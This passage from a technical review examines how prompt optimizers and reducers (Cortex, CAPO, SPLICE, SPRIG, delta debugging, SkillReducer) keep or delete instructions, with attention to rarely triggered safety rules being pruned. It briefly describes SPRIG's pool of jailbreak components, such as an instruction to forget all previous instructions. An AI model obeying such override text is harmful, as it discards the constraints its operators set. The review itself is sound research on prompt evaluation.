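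The presence of text can matter more than its content. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, cites two examples from coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software. In one study, rule files drawn at random from those shared by other developers helped an agent as much as carefully chosen ones. In another, adding a relevant skill lowered the scores of all four models tested on web development. For two of those models, an equally long skill unrelated to the task caused most of the same drop. Someone who compared these results only with runs without the added text would have attributed the gain or the drop to what the instructions said.

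Neutral replacement text is hard to write. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) checks whether a model needs an instruction by deleting it or replacing it with one of three weaker sentences. One replacement contains the phrase "should not be treated as an actionable requirement", which is itself an instruction. Chun and Elkins compared emotional pleas with neutral passages of similar length, but one of the neutral passages contains a request to decide strictly according to the rules. Even plainly irrelevant text can do harm, as GEPA's adversarial trivia did. It is therefore safer to test several different replacements than to rely on one.

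### Rules against emotional appeals

Chun and Elkins tested clauses that resemble safety rules. Eight models played a loan underwriter, a university officer handling grade appeals or a triage nurse. Each role had explicit criteria, such as a minimum credit score of 680, and a clause barring emotional narratives. The underwriter's clause states that "hardship narratives describing financial difficulty are inadmissible".

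In one scenario, an applicant with a credit score of 672 describes a personal crisis. The correct decision is to refuse the loan, with or without the story. Chun and Elkins measured how much the approval rate changed when an emotional story replaced a neutral passage. With the full prompt, the average change was −0.1 points, and the interval, from −1.7 to 1.4, was within their margin of ±3 points.

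A factorial experiment then tested every combination of two changes: removing the clauses and moving the story from a separate block into the list of case facts. Of 11,520 attempts, 10,473 produced valid answers.

| Clauses | Place of the story | Shift in approvals (points) | 95% interval | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Separate block | −0.8 | −4.3 to 2.6 | 5.5% |
| Present | Among the facts | 1.1 | −2.5 to 4.8 | 7.8% |
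| Removed | Separate block | −0.3 | −3.8 to 3.1 | 10.6% |
| Removed | Among the facts | 2.4 | −1.1 to 5.8 | 12.4% |

On average, removing the clauses changed the shift by only 0.9 points, while moving the story changed it by 2.3. A factorial design can also detect redundancy, for example if the clauses mattered only when the story was among the facts. Here the effect of removing the clauses differed by 0.8 points between the story's two positions.

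The clauses look close to inert in these scenarios, but the experiment doesn't establish that they are. Chun and Elkins say the shifts fall within their margin. The estimates do, but all four intervals extend past 3 points in one direction or the other. Judging by the widths of those intervals, the effect of removing the clauses could plausibly be anywhere from about −2.6 to 4.4 points.

Other text may also have compensated for the missing clauses, because the prompt template still restricted the models to admissible facts. In a separate experiment, Chun and Elkins removed the warning label on the story and the instruction to ignore it, but kept the clauses. Both experiments therefore left in some wording with a similar purpose.

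The clauses may also reduce invalid answers, which rose from 5.5% to 10.6% when the clauses were missing and the story was in its own block. Chun and Elkins attribute such failures to formatting. A test that counts only valid decisions would miss this change, though a hospital or bank using the system might notice it.

The nine scenarios were also clear-cut, so the numerical criteria usually settled the decision. In a borderline grade appeal outside this experiment, emotional stories raised approvals by 8.2 points, although the interval (−1.5 to 17.9) includes zero. A clause against emotional appeals would have more opportunity to change the decision in a case like that.

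### Cortex

Giampieri's tool, Cortex, tests individual instructions (rules and skills) for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A rule usually enters the agent's context automatically when the agent opens a matching file. With a skill, the agent sees a short description and decides whether to open the full text.

Cortex collects tasks from a developer's past sessions. Each task has broken code, the original request and a script that checks the fix. To test a rule or skill, Cortex runs each task three times with it and three times without it, alternating so that a change in the service affects both equally. It also records whether the rule loaded or the agent opened the skill.

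The score counts only tasks with exposure, meaning the item was in the agent's context in at least one rollout. On any other task, the agent read the same text in both versions, so any difference in results must be due to chance. For a skill, seeing the description alone counts as exposure, because it can influence an agent that never opens the rest of the skill.

The same comparison decides whether to add an item and whether to delete one. Cortex adds an item only if it fired, gained at least two runs overall and passed checks against making any single task worse. For deletions, it applies the following conditions in order:

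| Verdict on deleting the item | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| REJECT | Without the item, the agent loses at least two runs overall, two runs on one task, or any run on a task it had always passed | Item stays |
| UNMEASURED | No such loss, but the item never fired | Item stays |
| ACCEPT | No such loss, and the item fired | Cortex deletes the item |

If the data are incomplete or unreliable, Cortex repeats the test. It also deletes each accepted item before testing the next, so the deleted item can't hide the effect of a later one that has the same effect.

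UNMEASURED is the most useful verdict for safety text. An instruction for a situation that comes up twice a year looks useless in every test that lacks the situation, but Cortex doesn't treat that as a reason to delete it. To adapt this idea to a system prompt, where every sentence is always in context, a tester would have to record whether the relevant situation occurred. For example, the password sentence in the made-up privacy prompt was present in every rollout of the everyday test, but no question made it relevant.

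ACCEPT is weaker than an equivalence test. Suppose an item applies to six tasks that the agent always passes, and that removing it lowers the true pass rate to 97%. There would still be a 58% chance that all 18 runs pass, in which case Cortex would delete a functional item. The strict rule for tasks that always passed can also make Cortex keep useless items. If six tasks have a true pass rate of 95% with or without an item, Cortex will keep it more than half the time by chance alone.

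Scoring only exposed tasks can also bias the result, because exposure can depend on how a run is going. Zhang (2026) shows in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* that pairing runs on the same task doesn't solve this. Suppose half of all runs fail, and a useless rule loads only in the runs that are going to fail, when the agent starts searching the wrong folder. Runs that load the rule then pass 0% of the time, compared with 50% for runs with the rule removed. Cortex reduces this bias by counting all three runs of a task if the rule loaded in any of them, but the rule would still seem to lower the pass rate by about 7 points.

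### What Cortex found

Giampieri built a small software project with four conventions that Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke, such as a rule to read the time only through the project's clock module. A script played the developer and corrected the agent's mistakes. Cortex built a set of items from scratch in each of four independent runs, and Giampieri tested the results on tasks that Cortex had never seen.

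Across the four conventions, the pass rate rose from 21.5% with no items to 76.5%, a gain of 55.0 points (interval 34.1 to 74.1). On ordinary bugs with no convention to learn, it fell by 0.8 points. Giampieri also measured the no-items setup twice to see how much of such a difference could be noise. The two results differed by 3.3 points, more than the 3-point effect used as an example above. They came from separate batches, so a change in conditions may have contributed.

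The overall gain shows that the sets of items worked, but it is weak evidence of whether Cortex can recognize a useless or harmful item. Giampieri tested this with 20 placebos (plausible advice irrelevant to the project), five harmful items and four items known to be good. Cortex kept two of the good items and none of the placebos or harmful items.

The experiment shows that Cortex refuses items the agent never uses, but not that it can detect useless or harmful text the agent reads. All 20 placebos were skills, and the agent never opened them or the two harmful skills. Cortex's scoring script rejected 12 of the placebos because they never fired and reached no verdict on the other eight. The three harmful rules did load, but the agent already failed almost all the tasks in their tests, so the rules could do little to worsen the results. One test did include a task that the agent passed without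 the harmful rule and failed with it, but the script still reached no verdict.

Ten of these candidates, including seven placebos, appeared to improve the pass rate even though the agent never opened them. In nine of the ten, the gain was a single run. Without checking whether the agent had opened each candidate, a tester could easily have mistaken this luck for an effect.

The deletion test had eight items: four that Cortex had created earlier and four that Giampieri planted. Cortex reached the expected verdict on six. It kept its own four, but got only two of the planted ones right, deleting one placebo and skipping a skill that no task could reach. It kept the other placebo because two tasks passed less often without it, although the agent hadn't opened it in any of the 18 rollouts where it was available. The last planted item was a skill that the agent never opens, which Cortex left out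 of the test when it should have marked it UNMEASURED.

All of this comes from one artificial project. On structlog, a real open-source project, the agent made so few mistakes that Cortex learned nothing.

### The same text under another model

One of the four sets of items raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate by 66.7 points. The same set raised the pass rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, by 5.6 points, with an interval from −2.8 to 13.9. Without any items, Haiku had passed 20.8% of the new tasks and Sonnet 88.9%, so Sonnet's pass rate had little room to rise.

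Cortex retested the four items in this set with Sonnet 5 and marked two as removable. One was a rule about handling amounts of money, and Sonnet 5 passed every new money task without it. The evidence against the other, a checklist for adding export formats, is weaker. On new tasks of that kind, the pass rate was 11.1 points higher with the full set of items, with an interval from −11.1 to 38.9. That interval is too wide to show either that the checklist works or that it is inert.

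Deleting an item removed it from the agent's working files but not from the project's version history, and in 72 of 300 rollouts Sonnet 5 displayed an item's text from there. This probably doesn't explain the results of the two removals, because for those items the rollouts that read the deleted text passed less often than those that didn't. But a tester working with agents has to check that the agent can't still read a deleted passage.

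A passage can also go from helpful to harmful when the model changes. Giampieri cites a study in which guidance tuned for one coding model more than halved another model's success rate, though from a single run of each. In another study he cites, agent instructions and tools evolved with one model improved the results of several others. Since it is hard to predict whether a passage will help or harm a new model, Cortex queues every item for retesting whenever the developer switches models.

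## Limiting length while a prompt is being optimized

Testing a finished prompt sentence by sentence takes a lot of computation, so it would help if optimizers added less useless text in the first place. The simplest method is to cap the prompt's length, like a size limit on program trees. A cap shortened GEPA's prompts in Liu and colleagues' experiments without lowering average accuracy, but someone has to guess the right length in advance. Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, raised OPRO's default limit from 500 to 5,000 characters when they tested it on longer prompts.

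### Charging for length

Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, subtract a charge for length from each prompt's score:

adjusted score = accuracy − γ × (tokens in the prompt / tokens in the longest starting prompt)

CAPO evolves a population of ten prompts, each made up of an instruction and up to five worked examples. It applies linear parsimony pressure, a penalty proportional to a prompt's length, which it measures relative to the starting prompts. At the default penalty weight (γ = 0.05), a prompt as long as the longest starting prompt loses 5 percentage points from its score, and one twice as long loses 10.

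Zehle and colleagues varied γ on two tasks, sorting news articles by topic (AG News) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives the average test accuracy of the best prompts from three runs.

| γ | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.27 | 74.93 |
| 0.01 | 89.53 | 75.27 |
| 0.02 | 89.20 | 74.20 |
| 0.05 | 88.80 | 73.73 |
| 0.1 | 88.73 | 74.80 |

These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so the penalty seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on these tasks. Under the larger penalties, the average prompt in the population got shorter as the search went on and then levelled off.

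The penalty's effect on the length of the winning prompts is less clear. On AG News they averaged 110 words with the default penalty and 128 without it, but on GSM8K they averaged 481 with it and 297 without. (The paper's ablation table appears to swap the two tasks' lengths, so these figures follow its main results.) With three runs per setting, the GSM8K difference could be chance.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether a penalty removes inert instructions, because most of the text was worked examples (444 of the 481 words on GSM8K). A penalty can only favour a shorter instruction if the search produces one, and CAPO has no step for deleting a sentence from an instruction, although it can drop a whole example. The optimizer model only rephrases instructions or merges two of them, and Zehle and colleagues found that merging sometimes left repetitions.

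Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, charge only for growth beyond the starting prompt:

penalty = λ × max(0, length / starting length − 1)

If the starting prompt has 200 tokens and λ is 0.05, a 300-token prompt loses 2.5 points. Prompts of 200 tokens or fewer lose nothing, so the penalty encourages pruning only when a prompt is longer than the starting one.

Acharya and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the penalty can reduce accuracy. The prompt with the best adjusted score can be less accurate than the most accurate prompt by no more than the latter's penalty. If the most accurate prompt is twice the starting length, the loss is at most λ, or 5 points in this example. This limit applies only to the behaviour that the score measures. They also set λ to zero in every run they report, so the penalty is untested.

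### How a penalty deletes a safety sentence

Suppose a longer version of the made-up privacy prompt has 100 tokens, ten of them in the sentence that tells the target model to send nothing if the question contains a password. The longest starting prompt also had 100 tokens, γ is 0.05, and the test set has no questions with passwords.

| Prompt | Pass rate | Length charge | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
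| With the password sentence | 90.0 | 5.0 | 85.0 |
| Without it | 90.0 | 4.5 | 85.5 |

The prompt without the sentence wins, although the target model did equally well with both.

The optimizer might delete the sentence even with a more realistic test set, because the sentence has to raise the pass rate by more than 0.5 points to outweigh its length penalty. Suppose one real request in a thousand contains a password, and the target model sends half of those passwords when the sentence is missing. The sentence then raises the true pass rate by 0.05 points, a tenth of the penalty. The optimizer would delete it even with an unlimited and perfectly representative test set, and the shorter prompt would leak 500 passwords per million requests.

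The designer could prevent this by counting each leaked password as more than ten ordinary failures. But the weighting only works if a password appears in the tests, and a random sample of 300 requests, the size of CAPO's development set, would contain no passwords 74% of the time. The same problem affects any rule that is rarely triggered.

### Putting text out of reach

SPLICE also lets developers protect a passage directly. It divides the prompt into blocks, and the search can't change any block a developer marks as immutable. Ratle and Sebag's grammar similarly kept their search from producing formulas with inconsistent units.

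Acharya and colleagues tested this by adding seven fixed requirements, including safety text and a business rule, to a prompt for judging the sentiment of film reviews. The business rule, which applied to about 26% of the examples, was to escalate any review that contained the word "film" or "movie". The optimizer's score counted only correct sentiment labels, so obeying the rule lowered it. They compared four versions of the search: one with the requirements frozen, one with them editable, one that treated the whole prompt as a single editable block, and one with them editable but labelled "do not edit".

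The three editable versions scored about 10 points higher than the frozen one on sentiment, but about 17 points lower on a measure that also counted the requirements. The "do not edit" label didn't protect the business rule. The other kinds of requirement, including the safety text, stayed unchanged in every version, presumably because they didn't lower the sentiment score. These runs had no length penalty, so deleting text that merely failed to help earned no reward. A safety rule that makes a model decline some tasks could lower a task score just as the business rule did.

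Freezing a rule preserves its wording but not necessarily its effect. The target model obeyed the requirements 96.5% of the time with the starting prompt, but 66.8% of the time after the search rewrote the text around the frozen block. Acharya and colleagues don't know which edits weakened the rule, and they recommend testing behaviour even when the text is frozen. Freezing also keeps any inert sentences in the block.

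### Compressing when progress stalls

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between adding text to the prompt and cutting it. At each step, the optimizer model receives three examples the target model got right and three it got wrong, and rewrites the prompt to fix the errors while preserving what works. The rewrite replaces the current prompt only if it scores higher on the validation set.

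After five rejections in a row, the optimizer model instead compresses the prompt by merging or removing redundant parts and generalizing instructions about particular cases. The search continues from the compressed prompt even if the score hasn't improved, so the method, unlike GEPA, can accept a rewrite that only deletes inert sentences. The counterpart in genetic programming is to simplify programs during a run and return them to the population.

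In one of their examples, the target model decides whether a statement supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. After three rewrites, the validation score had risen from 89.3 to 94.6, and the prompt included advice on conditional clauses, presuppositions and references. Further additions lowered the score. Compression then removed the list of advice, and the score returned to 94.6, so the list as a whole made no measurable difference. Four steps later, a new version that mentioned beliefs, hypothetical scenarios and conditional statements scored 96.4. That last gain may reflect one more correct answer, since all the scores are consistent with a validation set of 56 items.

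Shi and colleagues tested the method with parts removed on TREC, the question-sorting task. Without compression, the score improved early and then fluctuated around a plateau while the prompt kept growing. With compression but no acceptance test, the search repeatedly got stuck on weaker prompts, so compression doesn't replace the acceptance test. In separate experiments on reasoning tasks, compressing after more or fewer than five rejections generally gave worse results.

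Compression is risky for safety text because the optimizer model is instructed to generalize narrow conditional rules, and many safety rules have that form. For example, it could rewrite "If the question contains a password, send nothing" as "Protect sensitive information", and a validation set without passwords wouldn't reveal any difference.

### Edits that remove text

Optimizer models tend to add text, but a search can instead choose its edits at random, including deletions. *SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2026) builds system prompts from a collection of 9,000 components, most of them single sentences. An edit can add, rephrase, swap, delete or merge components. Crossover combines a random subset of two prompts' components and keeps the new prompt about as long as its parents, as size-fair crossover tries to do for programs.

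SPRIG has no length penalty, so components spread or disappear according to how they affect the score. Over 25 rounds, prompts came to include two or three components about step-by-step reasoning and two or three about how to approach an answer. Role descriptions such as "You are a mathematician" appeared far less often than expected by chance, though they are common in human-written prompts.

The collection includes 1,000 safety components, such as "Avoid stereotyping and provide balanced perspectives." It also includes 1,000 jailbreak components meant to override a model's constraints, such as an instruction to forget all previous instructions. The search scores prompts on 42 benchmarks in seven categories, including mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. None of the categories covers refusing harmful requests. The search therefore evaluates both safety and jailbreak components by how well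 the model performs ordinary tasks.

Hazman and colleagues use genetic programming to evolve programs that edit a human-written prompt with operations such as removing, duplicating or summarizing a word, phrase or sentence. Their grammar also lets a program leave out four of the prompt's six sections, including the persona and the output format, so the search includes ablation.

Hazman and colleagues optimized prompts for 12 combinations of task and model. None of the winning prompts left out a section, and seven had at least one unedited section. They take this to mean that the search leaves text alone when it is already good. However, fitness depended only on the task score, so the search would not favour removing a section that had no effect on that score. The winning programs averaged 35.4 edits and may also contain introns, such as a step that removes a sentence followed by one that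 puts it back.

### Crediting individual rules

Most of these methods score the prompt as a whole. *SAGE* (Ran, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to trace mistakes to individual rules. Its rules are unrelated to safety and are for turning screenplays into storyboards, which are shot-by-shot plans for filming. Each rule describes a situation and what to do in it.

The target model writes a storyboard and lists the rules it used for each part of the scene. An evaluator compares it with a professional director's storyboard and describes where they differ. If the model used a rule that governs the faulty decision, the method revises that rule, and if no such rule exists, it adds one. It deletes rules that the model didn't use anywhere in the episode. The method can change at most 30% of the rules in a round.

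Ran and colleagues compared this with a version that received feedback only on whole episodes. Both started from the same rules and scored 74.2 out of 100 on 18 test episodes. With rule-level attribution, the score reached 77.8 in round 5 and stayed between 77.4 and 77.7 through round 10. Without it, the score peaked at 75.4 in round 3 and fell to 73.8 by round 10, slightly below its starting point. The researchers used the test episodes to select each version's best round, which biases both peak scores upward but doesn't explain the later decline. A language model scored the episodes, and on most criteria it agreed with a panel of three directors more closely than the directors agreed with one another.

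This kind of attribution needs no extra rollouts, but it relies on the target model to report which rules it used. The model may list a rule that made no difference, or follow one without listing it. Wilson and Kaur could record which instructions an ant program executed, but there is no equivalent record for the rules in a prompt.

SAGE deletes unused rules, whereas Cortex keeps items that never fire. The danger of deletion is limited in SAGE because each episode's rules come from that episode, and the final collection combines the rules from 50 episodes. The same policy would be much riskier for safety rules tested on everyday requests, where a rule about passwords might go unused for many rounds.

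### Saving rollouts without losing useful text

Controlling length during the search saves money as well as reviewing time. In CAPO, running the target model on candidate prompts accounts for about 97% of all input tokens, so shorter prompts leave more of the budget for further steps. Some methods also reduce evaluations by dropping candidates early. CAPO drops a prompt once enough others are significantly better, which avoids 44% of evaluations on average. Like the Tarpeian method, SPRIG rejects candidates without running them, but it uses predicted scores rather than length to choose which half of its population to discard.

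The drawback is that a sentence with no effect now may become useful after a later revision. A definition, for example, may do nothing until the optimizer model adds a rule that uses it. If a length penalty removes the definition first, the search has to rediscover it. Length tie-breaks cause the same problem in genetic programming. A search can recover, as in Shi and colleagues' example, where compression removed advice on conditionals and the optimizer model restored it a few steps later in a better prompt. But it did so because the validation examples rewarded that advice. They would not reward restoring a deleted rule about passwords if none of them contained a password.

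For a similar reason, Ran and colleagues merge two rules from different episodes only if both the situations and the instructions are very similar. A wrong merge permanently loses knowledge, whereas a missed one only leaves some redundancy.

Hazman and colleagues' method makes deletion reversible. Every editing program starts from the original prompt, so a mutation that takes out a "remove" step restores the deleted sentence exactly. Optimizers that rewrite the prompt directly could get much the same benefit by keeping a list of deleted sentences and occasionally testing whether restoring one improves the current prompt.

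## Reducing a finished prompt to the parts that work

A reviewer can also shorten a prompt after the search has ended by trying deletions and keeping those that do no harm. This takes a list of units to delete and a pass/fail test to run on each shortened version. Programmers have long used the same procedure to find the part of an input that crashes a program.

### Tokens, clauses, sentences or rules

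Deleting tokens one at a time can shorten a prompt a lot, but what remains may be hard to read. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* prunes a well-known request for step-by-step reasoning to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". The pruning raised a model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%, but reviewers would probably hesitate to approve a safety instruction written that way. Deleting a token can also reverse a rule, as removing "not" from "do not reveal names" would.

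Whole sentences stay readable but may combine several requirements. The made-up privacy prompt tells the target model to rewrite the question "without names, addresses or dates". If the test questions contain only names, the sentence counts as functional even though the words about addresses and dates were never tested. Clauses separate these requirements, but a clause such as "if the question contains a password" means nothing without its instruction. A complete rule with its exceptions and examples is the easiest unit to approve or reject, but an inert exception can remain inside a functional rule.

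Software can split a prompt into units. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) cuts a prompt at headings, list items and linking words, then has a language model merge very short fragments and split run-on clauses. It scores each unit by how much the target model's errors increase when the unit is removed. It computes this score only on examples the model already gets wrong, so the score doesn't reflect how much a unit helps the model keep its correct answers.

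A reviewer can also work from large units to small ones, deleting whole rules first and then clauses within the rules that remain. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller reduced a web page that crashed Mozilla in the same way, cutting it from 896 lines to one in 57 tests and then reducing that line character by character to a single tag.

### Deleting one unit at a time

Greedy backward elimination tries deleting each unit of the prompt in turn. If the shortened prompt passes the test, the unit stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The procedure repeats until a full pass removes nothing. Rakotonirina and colleagues shortened their gibberish prompts this way, one token at a time.

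A forty-sentence prompt takes 40 tests for the first pass and up to 820 in total if each pass removes only one sentence. The result depends on the order in which sentences are tested. If a prompt contains both "Do not reveal names" and "Never include anyone's name", the procedure deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. The surviving text is one working version of the prompt, and the deleted text may include sentences that would have worked just as well.

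The order of deletions can also affect the score. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* pruned a prompt for telling opinions from facts, trying deletions in random orders, and the runs ended with different prompts and considerably different accuracy. Its standard method goes from left to right and accepts a deletion if the score stays above a threshold, such as 96% of the best score so far. Accepting small drops helps the search continue when every remaining deletion lowers the score, but it would also let a prompt scoring 90 lose text worth more than three points.

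### Delta debugging

Deleting units singly is slow when most of a long text is useless. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describe delta debugging, which tries to delete large chunks first. Their minimizing algorithm, ddmin, works as follows:

1. Split the text into two chunks and test each chunk alone. If one passes, discard the rest and start again with that chunk.
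2. If no chunk passes alone, test the text with each chunk removed in turn. If one of these versions passes, discard the missing chunk and return to testing with the remaining ones.
3. If nothing passes, double the number of chunks and try again. Stop when every chunk is a single unit and no unit can go.

Here a pass means that the shortened prompt still produces the desired behaviour. (In debugging, the behaviour to preserve is a crash, so the original papers call it a failure.)

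Take a prompt with eight rules and a test that passes only if rules 2 and 7 are both present. Leaving out repeated tests, ddmin proceeds like this:

| Test | Rules in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1, 2, 3, 4; then 5, 6, 7, 8 | Both fail |
| 3–6 | 1, 2; then 3, 4; then 5, 6; then 7, 8 | All fail |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails |
| 8 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Passes, so rules 3 and 4 go |
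| 9 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | Passes, so rules 5 and 6 go |
| 10–13 | 1; then 2; then 7; then 8 | All fail |
| 14 | 2, 7, 8 | Passes, so rule 1 goes |
| 15 | 2, 8 | Fails |
| 16 | 2, 7 | Passes, so rule 8 goes |

Rules 2 and 7 each failed when tested alone, so ddmin stops after 16 different tests. Greedy elimination would find the same two rules in eight tests, plus two more to confirm that both are necessary. Testing rules in chunks wastes effort when there are so few of them.

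ddmin is fast when only a small part of a long text matters. If one unit out of 1,024 is enough by itself, ddmin finds it in at most 20 tests. In the worst case, *n* units take *n*² + 3*n* tests, which is 88 for eight rules and 1,720 for forty sentences. In one of Zeller's examples, ddmin started with a 755-character program that crashed a compiler. It cut the program to 188 characters in two tests but needed 731 more to reach 77. A prompt in which most sentences are functional would be similarly slow to reduce, and each test of a prompt may take a hundred rollouts or more.

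### What 1-minimal means

The result of ddmin is 1-minimal, meaning that it passes the test but fails if any single unit is removed. It isn't necessarily the smallest possible set. Suppose a prompt has three sentences:

1. "Never include anyone's name."
2. "Names are personal details."
3. "Remove all personal details."

If the first of three sentences is enough to keep names private, and the other two are enough only together, greedy elimination from the top deletes the first sentence and keeps the other two. That pair is 1-minimal, although the first sentence alone would have been enough.

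A 1-minimal prompt can still contain units that are safe to delete together. Suppose one rule tells the target model to end with a note about what it removed, and another to cut the final paragraph before sending. Deleting only the first rule makes the model cut part of the real request, and deleting only the second makes it send the note. Deleting both causes no problem, but ddmin might never try that combination. Checking every combination is impractical, since a set of 20 units has more than a million subsets.

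### When adding text causes a failure

Fewer tests are needed if results are monotone, meaning that adding text never turns a pass into a fail. If a set of rules fails, every smaller set drawn from it must also fail and need not be tested. In the eight-rule example, this makes half of the 16 tests unnecessary. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* explains that with this shortcut, the worst-case number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of units, as long as every test gives a clear result.

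*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) lists monotonicity as one of three assumptions behind delta debugging and notes that it may not hold in practice. Another assumption is that if two sets of units both pass, the units they share also pass. Redundant rules violate this, because "Do not reveal names" and "Never include anyone's name" may each pass alone but share no text.

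Prompts can easily violate monotonicity too, as GEPA's adversarial trivia did. Suppose that in the eight-rule prompt, rule 3 interferes with rule 7 unless rule 6 is also present. Greedy elimination from the last rule to the first keeps rule 6, because deleting it while rule 3 is still there causes a failure. It then deletes rule 3, which makes rule 6 inert. A second pass would reveal this by testing rules 2 and 7 alone. But a program using the shortcut would skip that test because a larger set containing both rules has already failed, so rule 6 would stay in the prompt. Instead of always skipping such tests, Tao and Xue's method skips them with a probability that depends on how often earlier results were monotone.

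Tao and Xue's remaining assumption is that each test gives a definite result, but a target model's random variation makes a single result unreliable. The first seven versions tested in the table each lack rule 2, rule 7, or both. If such a version still passes 20% of the time by luck, then with one run per test there is a 79% chance that at least one of the seven passes. The algorithm would then discard a necessary rule and never try restoring it.

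When test results vary between runs, a reducer can repeat every test and compare the results statistically. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, found this too slow for simulations of lifts and robots. Their faster versions of delta debugging accept promising deletions provisionally, postpone most of the repeated runs, and undo a deletion if those runs don't support it. A prompt reducer could use the same approach to run fewer rollouts.

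The test also has to be specific. Zeller reduced random inputs that crashed the text formatter NROFF. When any crash counted, one 1,000-character input shrank to three characters or fewer, but the short version caused a different crash. When the crash had to happen at the same place in the program, at least 55 characters remained. A test that checks only whether a model refuses harmful requests has the same weakness, because the instruction "Refuse every request" would pass it.

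### SkillReducer

In *SkillReducer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied ddmin to the short descriptions that coding agents use to choose skills. They also had a language model classify 15,107 paragraph-sized items from the main instructions of 90 user-created skills. Actionable rules made up 38.5% of the items, background 40.7%, examples 12.9%, templates 7.6% and repetition 0.3%.

For each description, a language model splits the text into clauses, and ddmin looks for a smaller set that still gets the skill selected for the right requests. To test each set, a model in a simulation must choose the correct skill from six candidates for every test query. Four of the other candidates are similar real skills, and a language model writes the fifth to be easily confused with the target. In one marketing skill, a long list of trigger phrases proved unnecessary, and the description shrank from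 87 tokens to 32.

Gao and colleagues then tried the shortened descriptions in Claude Code itself. If the agent no longer picked the skill when it should, their program restored up to three deleted clauses, starting with the most helpful. The results for 600 skills show how optimistic the simulation was:

- 252 descriptions worked as shortened.
- 245 worked after the program restored some clauses.
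- 39 had to go back to the original description.
- 64 skills failed to attract the test queries even with their original descriptions.

Harmful cuts had therefore passed the simulation in more than half of the 536 skills that originally worked. Simulation can help identify possible deletions, but this result is a strong reason to check them in the system where the prompt will run.

SkillReducer shortened descriptions by 48% on average. But 429 of the 600 skills had a missing or very short description, so SkillReducer wrote a new one for each and then shortened it. Much of the 48% is therefore text that the program had just added. It shortened the other 171 descriptions by 56.5% on average.

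SkillReducer shortens a skill's main instructions without using ddmin. It rewords the actionable rules more tightly and keeps them in the main file, and it moves examples, templates and background to separate files that the agent can open when needed. A language model checks that no important idea is missing. The agent then attempts five tasks per skill, and if the new version does worse than the original, SkillReducer moves the text that seems to be needed back into the main file.

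The main files ended up 39% shorter on average, and the mean task score rose from 0.722 to 0.742, compared with 0.684 without any skill. Gao and colleagues conclude that less text can be better because it distracts the agent less, but the evidence is mixed. They used the same tasks to guide the repairs and to calculate the final scores, which favours the shortened version. In two smaller experiments with 50 skills each, the shortened skills scored slightly below the originals (0.909 against 0.921, and 0.926 against 0.939). The agent still passed all 87 tasks in an outside benchmark, but it could do 86 of them without any skill.

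### Examples that serve as rules

Scores fell for 84 of the 600 skills. Gao and colleagues attribute half of these cases to skills the agent no longer needed and 17% to noise in the evaluation, which leaves about 28 genuine failures. The recurring cause was an example from which the agent had learned a requirement that the author had never stated as a rule.

A privacy prompt could easily include a requirement only in an example. Suppose it says to remove identifying details, and its one example also removes the name of the user's employer. A classifier would label the passage an example and move it elsewhere. The target model might then still remove names and addresses but leave the employer in. Before deleting an example, a reviewer should check whether it contains a requirement that appears nowhere else and, if so, write it as a rule.

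The 40.7% of items classed as background may still affect a model's behavior. The classifier labeled each item by the kind of text it was, and nobody deleted the items one by one to see what changed. SkillReducer also moved background into separate files instead of removing it, and agents opened those files about 30% of the time. Background that explains why a rule exists may help a model apply it to an unfamiliar case. Conversely, a rule classed as actionable may be inert.

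Restoring text didn't always bring the task score back to its original level. In 38 skills, the program moved text back into the main file because the score had dropped. By one count in the paper, 11 of these (28.9%) still scored below the original after two attempts; by another, seven did. Gao and colleagues suggest that the restored text distracted the agent, which would be another violation of monotonicity, but the program may also have restored the wrong text.

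### Skills that machines have revised

The skills in the SkillReducer study mostly came from public collections. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SkillZip*, tested SkillReducer on skills that an optimizer had revised over several rounds, which are closer to optimized safety prompts. Across three models and three benchmarks, it cut these skills by only 9.2%, and the average score fell from 0.570 to 0.544.

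Bai and colleagues argue that the redundancy in text added in response to failures is mostly repetition, and that such text is rarely off topic. The same warning might appear in an introduction, three branches of a procedure and an example. Their method, SkillZip, has a language model list every requirement in the skill. It then states each repeated requirement once, where it covers all the relevant cases, and copies unclear passages unchanged. SkillZip shortened the skills by 31.2%, with an average score of 0.577.

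SkillZip never runs the target model on a task, so it can't detect a useless rule that appears only once. For the same reason, it keeps a unique rule that no test would trigger, as long as the language model includes the rule in its list. Merging repeated rules could weaken a prompt if the target model complies because of the repetition, though the average scores here show no sign of that.

### Generic compression

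Many tools shorten prompts without distinguishing rules from other text. LLMLingua, one of the best known, estimates how predictable each token is to a language model (usually measured by perplexity) and drops the most predictable ones, on the assumption that they carry little information. Gao and colleagues compared LLMLingua with SkillReducer and three simpler methods on 50 skills, giving each method the same number of tokens.

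| Version of the skill | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.921 |
| SkillReducer | 0.909 |
| Direct rewriting by a language model | 0.866 |
| Cutting off the end | 0.791 |
| LLMLingua | 0.767 |
| Deleting random sentences | 0.694 |

LLMLingua did worse than cutting off the end of the text, probably because a word can be easy to predict and still matter. In "Do not share these details with anyone outside the company", the last few words are fairly predictable, but they determine whom the rule covers. SkillReducer had some advantages in this comparison because it uses test tasks to repair its output and lets the agent open text that SkillReducer has moved.

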